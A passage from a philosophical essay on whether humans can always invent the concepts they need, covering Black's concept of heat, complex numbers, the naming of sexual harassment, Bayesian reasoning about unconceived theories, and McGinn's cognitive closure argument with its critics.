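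Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, writes that changes of this kind are extremely difficult, for reasons that Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had explained by 1962, but that all normally developing children are capable of them. Many students begin by confusing heat with temperature, and many of them later learn the difference. But they have a teacher who already has both concepts, and Black had no such teacher. Their success shows that people can acquire a concept that someone else already has, but it is weaker evidence that someone will always be able to form a new concept without that help.

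### Square roots of negative numbers

In 1545 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Cardano considered how to divide 10 into two parts whose product is 40. No ordinary numbers work, because the largest possible product is 5 × 5, or 25. Cardano's method gave the answers 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15. These add up to 10, and by the usual rules of algebra their product is 25 − (−15), which is 40. But no number that Cardano knew has a square of −15, since the squares of positive and negative numbers are all positive. He called the result subtle but useless.

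It turned out to be useful for equations such as x³ = 15x + 4. One solution is 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. But the formula that Cardano had published for such equations gives the solution as

∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

Rafael Bombelli explained this in 1572. If we cube 2 + √−1, replacing √−1 × √−1 with −1, we get 2 + 11√−1, or 2 + √−121. So the first cube root is 2 + √−1. The second is 2 − √−1, and the two add up to 4. Bombelli had reached an ordinary answer using numbers that nobody could make sense of. Nineteenth-century mathematicians proved that for many equations of this type, no formula built only from roots of ordinary numbers can give the solutions.

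For more than two hundred years, mathematicians calculated with √−1 without being able to say what it was. Carey's account of bootstrapping describes children in a similar position with number words. Around 1800, Caspar Wessel and Jean-Robert Argand independently suggested treating numbers involving √−1 as points on a plane. Multiplying by √−1 is then a quarter turn, and two quarter turns reverse direction, as multiplying by −1 should.

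In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton showed that nobody needs to take a root of anything. He defined a complex number as a pair of ordinary numbers, with this rule for multiplying two pairs:

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

The pair (0, 1) multiplied by itself gives (−1, 0), which plays the part of −1. So (0, 1) is the mysterious √−1.

Nearly three hundred years separate Cardano from Hamilton, which makes this the slowest of the three inventions. Yet by the definitions used here, Cardano faced only a practical limit. Hamilton's rule uses pairs, addition, subtraction and multiplication, all of which Cardano had. He could have written it down, but he had no reason to choose it over the countless other rules for combining pairs. Mathematicians recognised it as the right one because they had spent so long calculating with √−1.

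### "Sexual harassment"

Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after eight years because a professor kept making sexual advances to her. She then applied for unemployment benefit. When a claims investigator asked why she had left, Wood "was at a loss" to describe it, according to an account by the writer Susan Brownmiller that Nick Willis quotes. She was refused the benefit and lost her appeal. In 1975 she went for help to Lin Farley, a former colleague who belonged to a women's discussion group. The women found that they had all experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for its subject, and somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

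The philosopher Miranda Fricker made this her main example of what she calls hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice. On Fricker's account, as Bartlett explains in *Children and Marginalization* (2022), society had no concept for these events because the people who suffered them were marginalised, so their experiences never became part of society's shared understanding. The professor also lacked the concept of sexual harassment, but he did not have to explain himself to a claims investigator.

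Women had put up with sexual harassment for as long as they had worked for men, but naming it took one meeting. Elzinga (2018) describes what women lacked in the 1950s and 1960s as conceptual skills, which feminists developed in discussion groups and public meetings in the early 1970s and then wrote into the law. The legal change took about ten years, and in 1986 the US Supreme Court accepted that sexual harassment can be illegal discrimination.

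Wood must have been able to describe what the professor did, because the group recognised it. But she seems to have lacked a way to say that these incidents were all of one kind, that other women suffered the same thing, and that it was an employer's responsibility. The herders, who lack the concept NUMBER, are in a similar position with their law about merging herds.

Unlike NUMBER, though, SEXUAL HARASSMENT seems easy to define. It is roughly unwelcome sexual behaviour towards somebody at work, and everyone had the concepts in that definition in 1974. Maitra (2018) supports this in *New Words for Old Wrongs*, arguing that such labels let us see an experience as a new instance of a wrong we already know about, but can also distort our understanding of the experience. For instance, "harassment" suggests something repeated, so people may be slow to apply it to a single serious incident.

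If that is right, the women overcame a practical limit, and intelligence had little to do with how long it lasted. The people who needed the concept had rarely compared their experiences, and lawmakers didn't need it. Of the three cases, only heat is a good candidate for an expressive limit that people overcame.

### The concepts nobody found

People's past success at inventing concepts doesn't show that they can always invent the one they need, because a concept gets into the historical record only if somebody invents it. Suppose that true theories need 1,000 concepts that nobody had in the year 1500, and that people have invented 300 of them since. Historians today would know of 300 successes and no failures whether people are capable of inventing all 1,000 or only 600.

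A fairer test would start with problems listed before anyone knew whether people could solve them. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published a list of 23. Mathematicians have since settled most of them, at least in part, and sometimes needed concepts that did not exist in 1900. In the tenth problem, Hilbert asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given equation of a certain type has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. The proof depends on an exact concept of what a procedure can compute, which logicians developed only in the 1930s.

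This is evidence that people can find the concepts a problem requires, because Hilbert chose his problems without knowing the answers. But he could list only problems he could state. The Florentines could not have listed "Where does the heat go when ice melts?" as an open question, because they would have needed Black's concept to ask it. The concepts we are least likely to find are probably also those we are least likely to notice we lack.

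### Darwin's missing alternative

Kyle Stanford (2006) draws a gloomier lesson from the history of science in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival they can think of. This is a good method only if they are likely to have thought of the true theory. Stanford argues that in the past they usually weren't, because they repeatedly missed alternatives that fitted the evidence of their time and that later scientists accepted. He sees no reason to believe that today's scientists are better at this, so our best theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has conceived.

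His main case is heredity in the nineteenth century. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which gather in the reproductive organs, pass to the offspring, and grow there into parts like the ones they came from. The theory, pangenesis, explained a great deal. Darwin believed that a blacksmith's children could inherit the strength his arms gained from work, and pangenesis explained how, since the stronger arms would throw off different gemmules. It also explained how a child could resemble a grandparent more than either parent, since some gemmules could lie dormant for a generation.

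In pangenesis, the parent's body causes the child's. Darwin did not consider that both might be effects of a common cause, hereditary material that passes down the generations and shapes each body. On that view, a child has her mother's nose because the same material produced both noses, and the mother's nose contributed nothing. Stanford finds similar oversights in the later theories of Francis Galton and August Weismann. Weismann did believe in such material, but he thought that a growing embryo divides it up, so that each kind of cell gets only the part it needs. Biologists now know that nearly every cell keeps the full set.

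Darwin already had the concepts CAUSE, PARENT, CHILD and MATERIAL, and he could have quickly understood the alternative if somebody had explained it to him. His failure to think of it therefore doesn't show that he lacked a concept. Gregor Mendel had published his experiments with peas two years before Darwin published pangenesis, though hardly anybody paid attention to them until 1900. So Stanford's examples mostly illustrate a practical limit. If scientists regularly miss theories that they could already state, they have presumably also missed some that need new concepts, but his examples don't directly show this.

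*Presume It Not* (2017) replies that biologists have long known the danger of accepting a theory because it is the best explanation available, and that they try to avoid doing so. It reexamines Stanford's nineteenth-century case and follows the study of heredity into the twentieth. It argues that biologists ask for evidence that a proposed cause exists and can produce the effect, independent of how much the cause would explain. Nobody had such evidence for gemmules, and Darwin himself called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis". By contrast, in 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues took DNA from one strain of bacteria, added it to another, and found that the second strain and its descendants acquired a trait of the first.

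This is a good answer where scientists can do such experiments. We can know that DNA can carry a trait without having considered every possible theory of heredity. But this answer concerns which theories we should believe, and gives no reason to think that we can state all the theories worth considering.

Stanford's evidence also comes entirely from theories that somebody later thought of, since he could not otherwise name the alternatives that Darwin and Weismann missed. It therefore supports the view that scientists are missing important theories at any given time, but it fits equally well with the view that they eventually find them all.

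### Leaving room for theories nobody has stated

If Stanford is right, a careful reasoner should reserve some belief for theories she can't yet state. This is hard to do in Bayesianism, the standard theory of rational belief. A Bayesian gives each theory on her list a probability between 0 and 1. When evidence arrives, she multiplies each theory's probability by how strongly that theory predicted the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A theory that isn't on her list effectively has a probability of zero, and evidence can't raise it, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

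The obvious remedy is to add "something else" to the list, but she can then still do little more than compare the theories she has, and can hardly judge whether any of them is true. Suppose she gives theory A a probability of 0.6, theory B 0.3 and "something else" 0.1. She then gets an experimental result that had a probability of 0.2 under A and 0.4 under B. Multiplying gives 0.12 for each, so A and B are now equally probable. But the result has no definite probability under "something else". If all the missing theories ruled the result out, "something else" would fall to 0, and A and B would each be at 0.5. If they all guaranteed it, "something else" would rise to about 0.29, and A and B would each be at about 0.35.

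Now go back to the moment before the experiment, and imagine that somebody proposes a new theory, C. The reasoner can pay for it out of the reserve:

| | Before C | After C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Theory B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Theory C | – | 0.08 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A is still twice as probable as B. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, argue that, in general, becoming aware of a new possibility should leave the ratios between the old ones unchanged. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities, and their probability goes to the remaining ones in proportion to what each already had. In Karni and Vierø's model the reverse happens, and the new possibility takes its probability from the old ones in proportion, so there need not be a reserve. If the reasoner had started with only A at 2/3 and B at 1/3,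 and then gave C 0.08, A would fall to about 0.61 and B to about 0.31, keeping the ratio at 2 to 1.

They derive the rule from how people choose between bets. If A is twice as probable as B, a person who cares only about the average payoff should be indifferent between a bet that pays $10 if A is true and one that pays $20 if B is true. When she hears about C, she realises she might win neither bet. But both pay nothing if C is true, so C gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. She should remain indifferent, so the ratio stays at 2 to 1.

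The rule does not determine how much probability C should get. Karni and Vierø accept this, and point out that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine people's starting probabilities either. That is a fair reply, but the rule still leaves out most of what we would like to know. One of their examples is Columbus, who could not have counted an unknown continent among the possible outcomes of his voyage. If he had become aware of the possibility while at sea, the rule would have required him to keep the same ratio between his probabilities of reaching India and of drowning, but it would not have determined how likely he should think the continent was.

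After C, the reserve has only 0.02 left for all future theories. The philosopher John Earman worried that later theories would have to start with smaller and smaller probabilities. Finding a theory she had missed also makes the reasoner more confident that she hasn't missed any others, when if anything it should make her less confident.

### When a new theory changes the old comparison

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that Karni and Vierø's rule is not a general requirement of rationality. In one example, you see your partner, who told you she would be working late, go into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now think it much more likely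 than before that they are just good friends rather than having an affair. You have broken the rule by changing the ratio between two old possibilities, but it would be strange to call you irrational.

They say the same about special relativity. Before Einstein, physicists could already wonder whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Once they accepted Einstein's theory, they changed their minds about this question.

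The numbers in the table show why the rule can't hold for everything at once. Suppose that on theory A the measured speed of light varies with the observer's motion, and that on theories B and C it doesn't. Before C is introduced, and leaving "something else" aside, "it varies" has 0.6 and "it doesn't vary" has 0.3, a ratio of 2 to 1. Afterward, "it doesn't vary" has 0.38 and "it varies" still has 0.6, so the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. The ratio between the claims changed because the reasoner kept the ratio between theories A and B, and she would have had to change that ratio to keep the one between the claims.

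So the rule needs a restriction. It works for rival theories when the new theory excludes all of them and has no bearing on which of them is better. Karni and Vierø's bets have this feature, since both pay nothing if C is true. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule holds when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison.

A defender could say that in the surprise party case you first become aware of the party and keep your old ratios, and then learn something from thinking about it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two stages that could count as learning. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently. He separates revising the set of possibilities from extending one's beliefs to cover the new set, and argues that we need a theory of the first step before we can say what rule the second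 should follow.

The case of heat supports him. Black split the concept in which the Florentines had stated all their theories, rather than adding another theory to their list. "The large fire gives more heat than the small one" was a single claim for them, but for Black it could mean that the large fire is hotter or that it gives off a greater quantity of heat. The Florentines had no probability for either of these claims, so there is no old ratio to preserve. Steele and Stefánsson similarly describe growing awareness as replacing one whole set of possibilities with another.

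Schipper (2025) suggests how to allow for more drastic changes of mind. His reasoner has several candidate sets of probabilities, with a degree of confidence in each, and uses the set she is most confident in. When she becomes aware of something new, she updates every set by Karni and Vierø's rule and also updates her confidence in each. Even if she was only slightly unsure of the set she was using, she may now switch to another. To an observer, she will then seem to have abandoned her old probability ratios, although she followed the rule throughout.

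### Open-minded Bayesianism

In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed open-minded Bayesianism, in which a reasoner should reserve some probability for "something else", meaning theories she doesn't know, without putting a number on it. Most of the time she ignores this reserve and reasons as if the truth is among the theories she knows. When somebody proposes a new theory, she takes it out of the reserve, decides what probability it should have had at the start, and works out what her old evidence implies about it.

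They illustrate this with a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She believes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The chance of this is about 3 in 10,000 in a careless kitchen (0.2⁵) and 1 in 10 billion in a careful one (0.01⁵). If she started out thinking the two equally likely, she should now think a careless kitchen more than three million times as likely as a careful one.

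But even a careless kitchen would rarely produce five infected dishes out of five, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she thinks contaminated strips were as likely as a careless kitchen before the tests, the five results now make them 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen. She has learned nothing more about the food, but the results that overwhelmingly favoured a careless kitchen now favour an explanation she hadn't considered.

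Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the reserve unspecified, so the probability given to later theories doesn't have to come out of what remains of a fixed 0.1. They accept that, as a result, the inspector can never say how probable it is that the kitchen is careless, only how probable it is if one of the theories on her list is true.

Steele and Stefánsson have a more basic doubt about any such reserve. "Something else" means everything apart from the theories on the list, so a reasoner would seem to need some idea of the full range of possibilities to understand it, and she can't have that if she can't state some of them. They concede that people have beliefs about many things they can't spell out, but they see no proof that a rational person has to keep a reserve.

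Giving new theories credit for old evidence is also risky. Ordinary Bayesians have a guarantee that, with enough evidence, their predictions will come to match those of the true theory, if it was on their list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, because people can make up theories to fit the data. After ten tosses of a fair coin, someone can propose that fate had determined exactly that sequence. This theory gives the tosses a probability of 1, while the theory that the coin is fair gives them a probability of 1 in 1,024. The fate theory will probably fail within a toss or two, but by then someone can propose another. A reasoner who keeps giving such theories full credit may never settle on the truth. The paper's remedy is to give a new theory no advantage from evidence that predates it.

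This is safer, but it would stop the inspector from using her five positive tests as evidence that the strips are contaminated. She would have to test more dishes, or preferably some clean water. It would also have given Black no credit for explaining Fahrenheit's old experiment. It is hard to see how one rule could treat both Black and the believer in fate fairly, because they differ in how they came up with their theories, and the probabilities don't reflect that.

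### Whether the record supports "no ceiling"

None of these methods distinguishes a theory that nobody has stated yet from one that nobody could ever state. Both are part of "something else". When the reasoner moves 0.08 of her reserve to theory C, she learns that at least some of the reserve was for theories that someone could state, but she doesn't learn whether the same is true of the remaining 0.02.

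The record gives some support to the weaker reading of "no ceiling", on which people can always invent more concepts. At every date historians have studied closely, people lacked concepts they were capable of having. Nearly thirty years passed between the mixing experiment and Black's explanation of it, and almost three centuries between the first use of √−1 and Hamilton's account of it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the supply of new concepts ran out in our lifetimes. But a ceiling still far above us would produce the same history, so the record is a reason to expect more new concepts, though not an endless supply. People also may not invent a concept even when they can. If Wood had not gone to Farley, the claims investigators might have lacked the concept they needed for much longer.

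The stronger reading, that their inventions leave no gaps, would need different evidence, which independent inventions might seem to provide. Wessel and Argand both thought of the plane of complex numbers. Johan Wilcke in Sweden independently discovered that melting ice takes up heat without getting warmer. Chinese mathematicians had rules for negative numbers many centuries before most Europeans accepted them. Biologists use overlaps like these to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If two teams each catch 50 fish at random, and 25 fish are in both catches, the first team must have caught about half of all the fish, so the lake holds about 100. By the same reasoning, if different people keep finding the same concepts, there may not be many left to find.

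The calculation assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. If both teams use nets with the same mesh, they will never catch the smallest fish, and their estimate will leave those fish out however well their catches agree. Similarly, every inventor in the record had a human mind, and most were working on problems that other people had already noticed. So the overlaps may suggest that people are good at finding the concepts human minds can reach, but they can't show how many other concepts there are.

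## Whether some concepts are closed to human minds

Nobody can produce a clear example of a concept that humans could never have, because explaining it would show that we can have it. We could at most describe it from outside, as the herders describe what the traders' marks do. Some philosophers still think such concepts probably exist. Colin McGinn believes the concept that would explain consciousness is one of them. Critics reply either that the idea makes no sense or that nobody has given a good reason to believe it.

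### Whether we could recognise a language we cannot translate

Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973) is the best-known attack on the idea. He equated a set of concepts with a language, or with a group of languages that people can translate into one another. Two peoples could then have wholly different concepts only if translation between their languages failed completely, and Davidson asked what evidence could ever show that it had failed.

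Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present herself as believing it. So to count her noises as speech, we have to attribute beliefs and intentions this detailed to her, and Davidson thought we probably could not do that without translating her words. If he was right, any evidence that she is speaking is also evidence that we can translate her, and we could never have grounds for calling something an untranslatable language. He admitted that the argument remains obscure until someone explains more about how translating people relates to describing their beliefs.

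A defender of alien concepts might argue for them in stages. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they seemed to tell us so, we should wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

Yet people can have evidence that others are communicating without knowing quite what they say. Suppose that whenever a trader sends a stick with marks scratched on it to his partner in the next valley, the partner arrives with exactly one rope for each animal. The herders can tell that the stick carried a message, although they lack the concept the marks express. Davidson could rightly answer that they have translated part of the message, since they know it concerns ropes and animals, but translation need only fail in part for a concept to be closed.

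Davidson treated partial failure of translation separately. He argued that we can interpret a speaker only by assuming that she agrees with us about most things, and that where she seems to disagree, we can't sharply separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. According to *Conceptual schemes* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that no one could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. This leaves room for speakers who share most of our concepts and have a few that we lack. Davidson also chose to ignore asymmetrical cases, in which one people can translate everything the other says but not the reverse. The traders and the herders are such a case, and so are humans and any mind with concepts closed to us.

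In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can talk and argue but could never understand general relativity. If they were alone in the world, one of them could reason like Davidson and conclude that there is nothing they cannot conceive. That person would be wrong, and Nagel thought we could be wrong in the same way. He believed we can make sense of this possibility without knowing what we are missing, because we have a general idea of everything that exists.

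*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* suggests an answer on Davidson's behalf. A child may know all the words in a sentence and still be unable to conceive the truth it expresses. Similarly, we may be able to state every truth in our language even though some are too hard for us to understand. This preserves Davidson's claim about language but concedes most of what a defender of closure wants, since we would still be unable to understand some of the truths we can state.

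Hernández Iglesias raises another difficulty in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, arguing that Davidson's rejection of untranslatable languages conflicts with any explanation of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. A three-year-old speaks a language, but nobody could translate Kant into her English. She will outgrow this limit, whereas the people in Nagel's example will not. Still, her case shows that speakers of a real language can hear things said around them that their language cannot yet express.

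### Whether there are facts that nobody could state

Even if we could recognise a mind with concepts we lack, it might not be able to state any facts that we can't. A fact is ineffable, in the sense used here, if no human could ever state or think it. In *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Hofweber uses the way we generalise about facts to argue that none are ineffable.

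Hofweber thinks that general claims about facts sum up sentences of our own language. "Everything she told me is true" roughly sums up a long list: if she told me that it is raining, then it is raining; if she told me that the road is closed, then the road is closed; and so on. Talk about the stones in a field is different, because the stones exist whether or not we have names for them. If facts were like stones, it would be surprising if human languages could express all of them. But on Hofweber's view, an ineffable fact would require such a list to include a true item of the form "it is a fact that such-and-such, and nobody can state that such-and-such". Every item of that form states what it says nobody can state.

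Nagel's people could use the word "fact" in the same way. They would then be right to say that they can state every fact, even though they could not understand general relativity. So if Hofweber is correct, we can't truly say that there are facts beyond us. But other minds might have theories that we could never understand and that serve them as well as general relativity serves us, which is nearly as worrying.

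Matti Eklund considers a more drastic difference in *Alien Structure* (2024). Most of our sentences pick out a thing and say what it is like or how it is related to other things. Eklund asks whether a language could work differently, and whether such a language might describe reality better than ours does. "It is raining" gives a faint idea of such a language, since nothing does the raining. So does the Nootka sentence that Sapir translated as "it stones down". Speakers who had only sentences of this kind might not have concepts in the sense used here, because they would not divide the world into things with properties and relations. If we lacked something they had, looking for a missing concept would not help us find it. It is hard to say whether they would know anything we couldn't state, or would only state the same things differently.

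### McGinn's argument about consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn says that a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. In the terms used here, such a mind faces an acquisition limit. Closure is usually relative to a kind of mind, so armadillos, unlike humans, are closed to elementary arithmetic. Whether a mind is closed to a property has no bearing on whether the property exists. Electrons exist even though monkeys presumably can't conceive of them.

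His clearest illustration is a mind whose ideas are all copies of what it has perceived, as Hume thought ours are. This mind could never form the concept of a molecule. It could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it gets hotter, and it could wonder why, but it could never find the explanation, because the explanation involves molecules.

McGinn thinks that we are in this position with consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why we are conscious, since the alternative would be a miracle. He calls this property P, and argues as follows that we can't form a concept of it:

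1. Introspection does not reveal P. By attending to a pain, we learn what it is like but not how it depends on the brain. Analysing our concept of pain doesn't tell us either.
2. Perception does not reveal P. Our senses show us things in space, and no arrangement of parts in space would make it intelligible that a brain is conscious.
3. Inference from what we perceive does not lead to P. To explain physical events in the brain, we need only more physical concepts. We don't need CONSCIOUSNESS to explain them, so we don't need the concept of whatever explains consciousness.
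4. We have no other way to form a concept of P.

McGinn also argues that if we knew in general how brains produce experiences, we would know how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. He thinks we would then have to know what that experience is like, and that we can't, because we can form concepts only of the kinds of experience we have ourselves. If he is right, we can't have a theory that covers every species, but we might still have one of human consciousness. The general theory also might not require us to know what the bat's experience is like. It might be enough to describe it as the experience bats have when they locate a moth.

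P need not be complicated. Consciousness appeared early in evolution and many animals have it, whereas language came late, yet McGinn thinks we understand language better. He concludes that the theory of consciousness is probably simpler than some theories we already have. The limit is not a practical one, because greater intelligence would not help us find P. Descendants with much larger frontal lobes would be no closer to it if they formed concepts the same way we do.

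The third step is the weakest because it considers only people who are trying to explain physical events in the brain. Researchers can also ask people what they are feeling while recording their brain activity, and then look for something that explains why the feelings and the activity occur together. McGinn considers introspection and perception separately, and gives little reason to think that combining them wouldn't help.

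McGinn might answer that any concept formed in this way would be too much like the ones the researchers started with. In his view, we formed the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. But Bombelli calculated with √−1 long before anybody could say what it was, and he didn't arrive at it by imagining a smaller version of anything. McGinn also says that mathematical concepts do not seem to depend on perception or introspection. He uses this to imagine a mind, perhaps God's, that could solve the problem by thinking about brains and consciousness the way we think about numbers. If people can already form concepts this way, the fourth step is in doubt, and McGinn needs to explain why they can do it for numbers but never for the brain.

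McGinn later offered a broader diagnosis, which Vlerick (2014) sets out in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. It holds that people understand a subject by finding its basic elements and the laws by which these combine, as in physics, grammar and geometry. He thinks that brain parts do not add up to consciousness in this way. Vlerick objects that statistical sciences such as economics and epidemiology don't seem to fit the pattern. McGinn accepted that he was only making a "stab" at a theory of how people think, so the theory is weak support for the claim that some ideas will always be beyond them.

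### Whether any structured mind must be limited

Fodor (1983) argued more generally for closure, which he called epistemic boundedness. Anything that thinks must have some structure, since unstructured things, such as bricks, have no beliefs and learn nothing. He doubted that a mind could have a definite structure without that structure limiting what it could believe. He concluded that for any mind, including ours, some truths are probably unthinkable.

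Noam Chomsky reached a similar view by comparing science with language. He holds that children are born with a faculty for learning languages with a certain kind of grammar, and that they could not pick up other possible languages in the same way. He suggests that people also have a "science forming faculty" that gives them access to some theories and not others. He uses "problems" for the questions we could answer and "mysteries" for the ones our faculty prevents us from answering. How parents pass traits to their children was a problem, for example, because biologists eventually solved it. Scientists of another species might have a different faculty, and some of our mysteries might be problems for them. Chomsky doesn't think anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries.

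Vlerick accepts that a mind with a definite structure can represent things only in certain ways, but he denies that there must therefore be things it can't represent. He imagines two creatures that locate points on a surface. One uses a pair of coordinates. The other divides the surface into a grid, divides the square containing the point into smaller squares, and repeats this until the square is small enough. Even if neither can think in the other's way, both can locate any point as precisely as they like.

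This shows that constraints don't always lead to closure, but the example works because both systems cover the whole surface. A creature with only one coordinate is also constrained, and it can't tell apart two points that differ only in the other coordinate. Vlerick gives no reason to think that we resemble the first two creatures more than the third. He argues only that being constrained doesn't imply being closed.

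McGinn has since described closure as a law of biology. *Cognitive Closure Generalized* lists ten kinds, including the limits of our eyesight, attention and memory, and our trouble with long sentences and long arguments. He thinks the best explanation is that a brain that could know everything would need too many resources, so animals evolve the abilities they need to survive and few others.

Several items on his list are practical limits, which people can often get around with pencil and paper. The explanation based on the resources brains need is also incomplete. As McGinn admits in a footnote, we know many things that don't help us survive, because abilities that do help us have by-products. Quantum mechanics is presumably one of these by-products. We therefore can't tell from the resources brains need whether the theory of consciousness could be another.

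### The analogy from animals

McGinn also argues by analogy with other animals. A monkey can understand some things that a rat cannot, and we can understand some things that a monkey cannot. Human minds also evolved, so he concludes that we should expect some things to be closed to us.

Daniel Dennett replied that monkeys are not baffled by electrons, because a monkey can't understand the question of what an electron is, let alone the answer. McGinn says that we understand the question about consciousness but can never understand the answer, and no animal seems to be in that position. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett illustrated his objection with the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. One of its books must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could give in fewer than 500 pages of short English sentences. Dennett asked why we couldn't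 understand that book if we can understand all its sentences.

Uriah Kriegel (2003) held it to be a conceptual truth that anyone who can formulate a problem can also formulate its solution, because understanding a question involves understanding its possible answers. For example, anyone who understands the question "Has the herd grown?" understands both possible answers, that it has and that it hasn't.

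Kriegel's claim is less plausible for questions that begin with "what" or "why". The herders can ask what the traders' marks mean, although the answer requires the concept NUMBER. People could ask what caused the plague long before anybody had the concept of a bacterium. They knew the answer would have the form "it was caused by such-and-such", but knowing the form didn't give them the concept they needed to complete it.

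Dennett's book has a similar problem. The library certainly contains a best attempt in short English sentences, but that attempt may not be a solution. If the solution needs a primitive concept that we can't acquire, the book must either leave it out or name it with a word we could repeat but not reason with. Even if we understood every sentence, we might lose track of the whole, as the herders might with twenty-three pairs.

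Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, defends the analogy more directly by separating linguistic from non-linguistic closure. A mind is linguistically closed to a property if it would have to understand questions about the property in order to grasp it, and non-linguistically closed if it would not. Dennett himself wrote that chimpanzees may readily grasp things inaccessible to dogs and dolphins. Presumably none of these animals can understand questions as we do, so a difference in that ability can't explain why the chimpanzees do better. If some animals are closed to some things for reasons unrelated to questions, our ability to understand questions doesn't show that we are free from the same kind of closure.

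Demircioglu grants that people can understand a question about any property, and he thinks this takes very little. Someone who asks "What is that property that theoretical physicists call 'space-time'?" has understood a question about space-time. Nagel's people could ask this too and would still never understand general relativity. In the terms used here, they could describe the concept without grasping it.

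He doesn't claim much for the analogy. He compares it with Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in having moons and sunlight. Such an argument can make a possibility worth taking seriously, but it doesn't make it likely. Demircioglu also thinks it unclear whether the closure that McGinn alleges is linguistic. The differences between people and animals weaken the analogy too, because people teach each other, write things down and build on what earlier generations found out, while a chimpanzee that can't work something out has far less help available.

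### Making sense of a theory and having one

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two senses of "understanding". In one sense, we understand part of the world if we have a true and coherent account of it. In the other, we understand a theory if it makes intuitive sense to us, whether or not it is true. They call a mind representationally closed to a property if it could never produce the true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if the theory could never make intuitive sense to it. There are then four possibilities:

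| | A theory makes sense to us | The true theory could never make sense to us |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **We can produce the true theory** | Much of ordinary science | Possibly quantum mechanics |
| **We can never produce the true theory** | We are satisfied with a false theory | We are closed in both senses |

According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn concludes from our bewilderment about consciousness that we can never produce the true theory of it. They say he overlooks the possibility that we could produce a true theory without grasping it intuitively. Quantum mechanics, for example, implies that a particle can be in two places at once. This may never make intuitive sense to anyone, but physicists can still use the theory to describe how particles behave.

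The charge applies to the second step of McGinn's argument. There he asks readers to think of something they could perceive in the brain that would remove the mystery, and he treats their failure as evidence that perception can't reveal P. But their failure may only show what people find intelligible. P could be something we perceive every day without recognising it as an explanation.

It is less fair to say that he overlooked the possibility of having the right theory and still being baffled, because he discusses a similar view. On that view, we would feel that something was missing even if we had P. He replies that if God gave us P "on a plate", we would stop being puzzled. He offers little argument for this. If he is right, though, our puzzlement shows that we don't have P yet, but not that we never will.

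Vlerick and Boudry's distinction between having a theory and finding it intuitive also leaves out an ability that falls between the two, which is reasoning with the theory's concepts. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Few people, if any, can picture one, but it is easy to work out how many corners it has. When a square slides out of its own plane to make a cube, each of its 4 corners becomes two corners of the cube, one where it started and one where it stopped, so the cube has 8. Sliding the cube in a fourth direction would double the number again, to 16. The tesseract would also have 32 edges, made up of the cube's 12 edges where it started, the same 12 where it stopped, and one traced by each of the 8 moving corners. Someone who can reason like this grasps the concept TESSERACT to some extent,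 even if she can't picture one.

Physicists grasp quantum mechanics in the same sense. Boudry and colleagues point out that experts can often roughly predict a result before doing a full calculation, and can feel that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why. So quantum mechanics is not a good example of a theory that people have but can't grasp.

A better example would be a formula that takes a scan of somebody's brain and correctly gives the strength of their pain. Suppose a computer finds the formula and nobody can see why it works. McGinn would say the formula only describes the connection between brains and pain that P is supposed to explain. Now suppose the computer also prints the true theory of P, and people can use it to make predictions but can't reason with its main concept. Vlerick and Boudry could say we had access to P. McGinn's definition requires a grasp of P or an understanding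 of T, so we might still be closed to P in his sense.

Boudry and colleagues say that McGinn's position becomes "far less interesting" if he means only that some theories will be very hard to understand once we have them. But if nobody could ever reason with a theory, that would be a different kind of limit, and it would matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know why brains are conscious.

### Aids to thought

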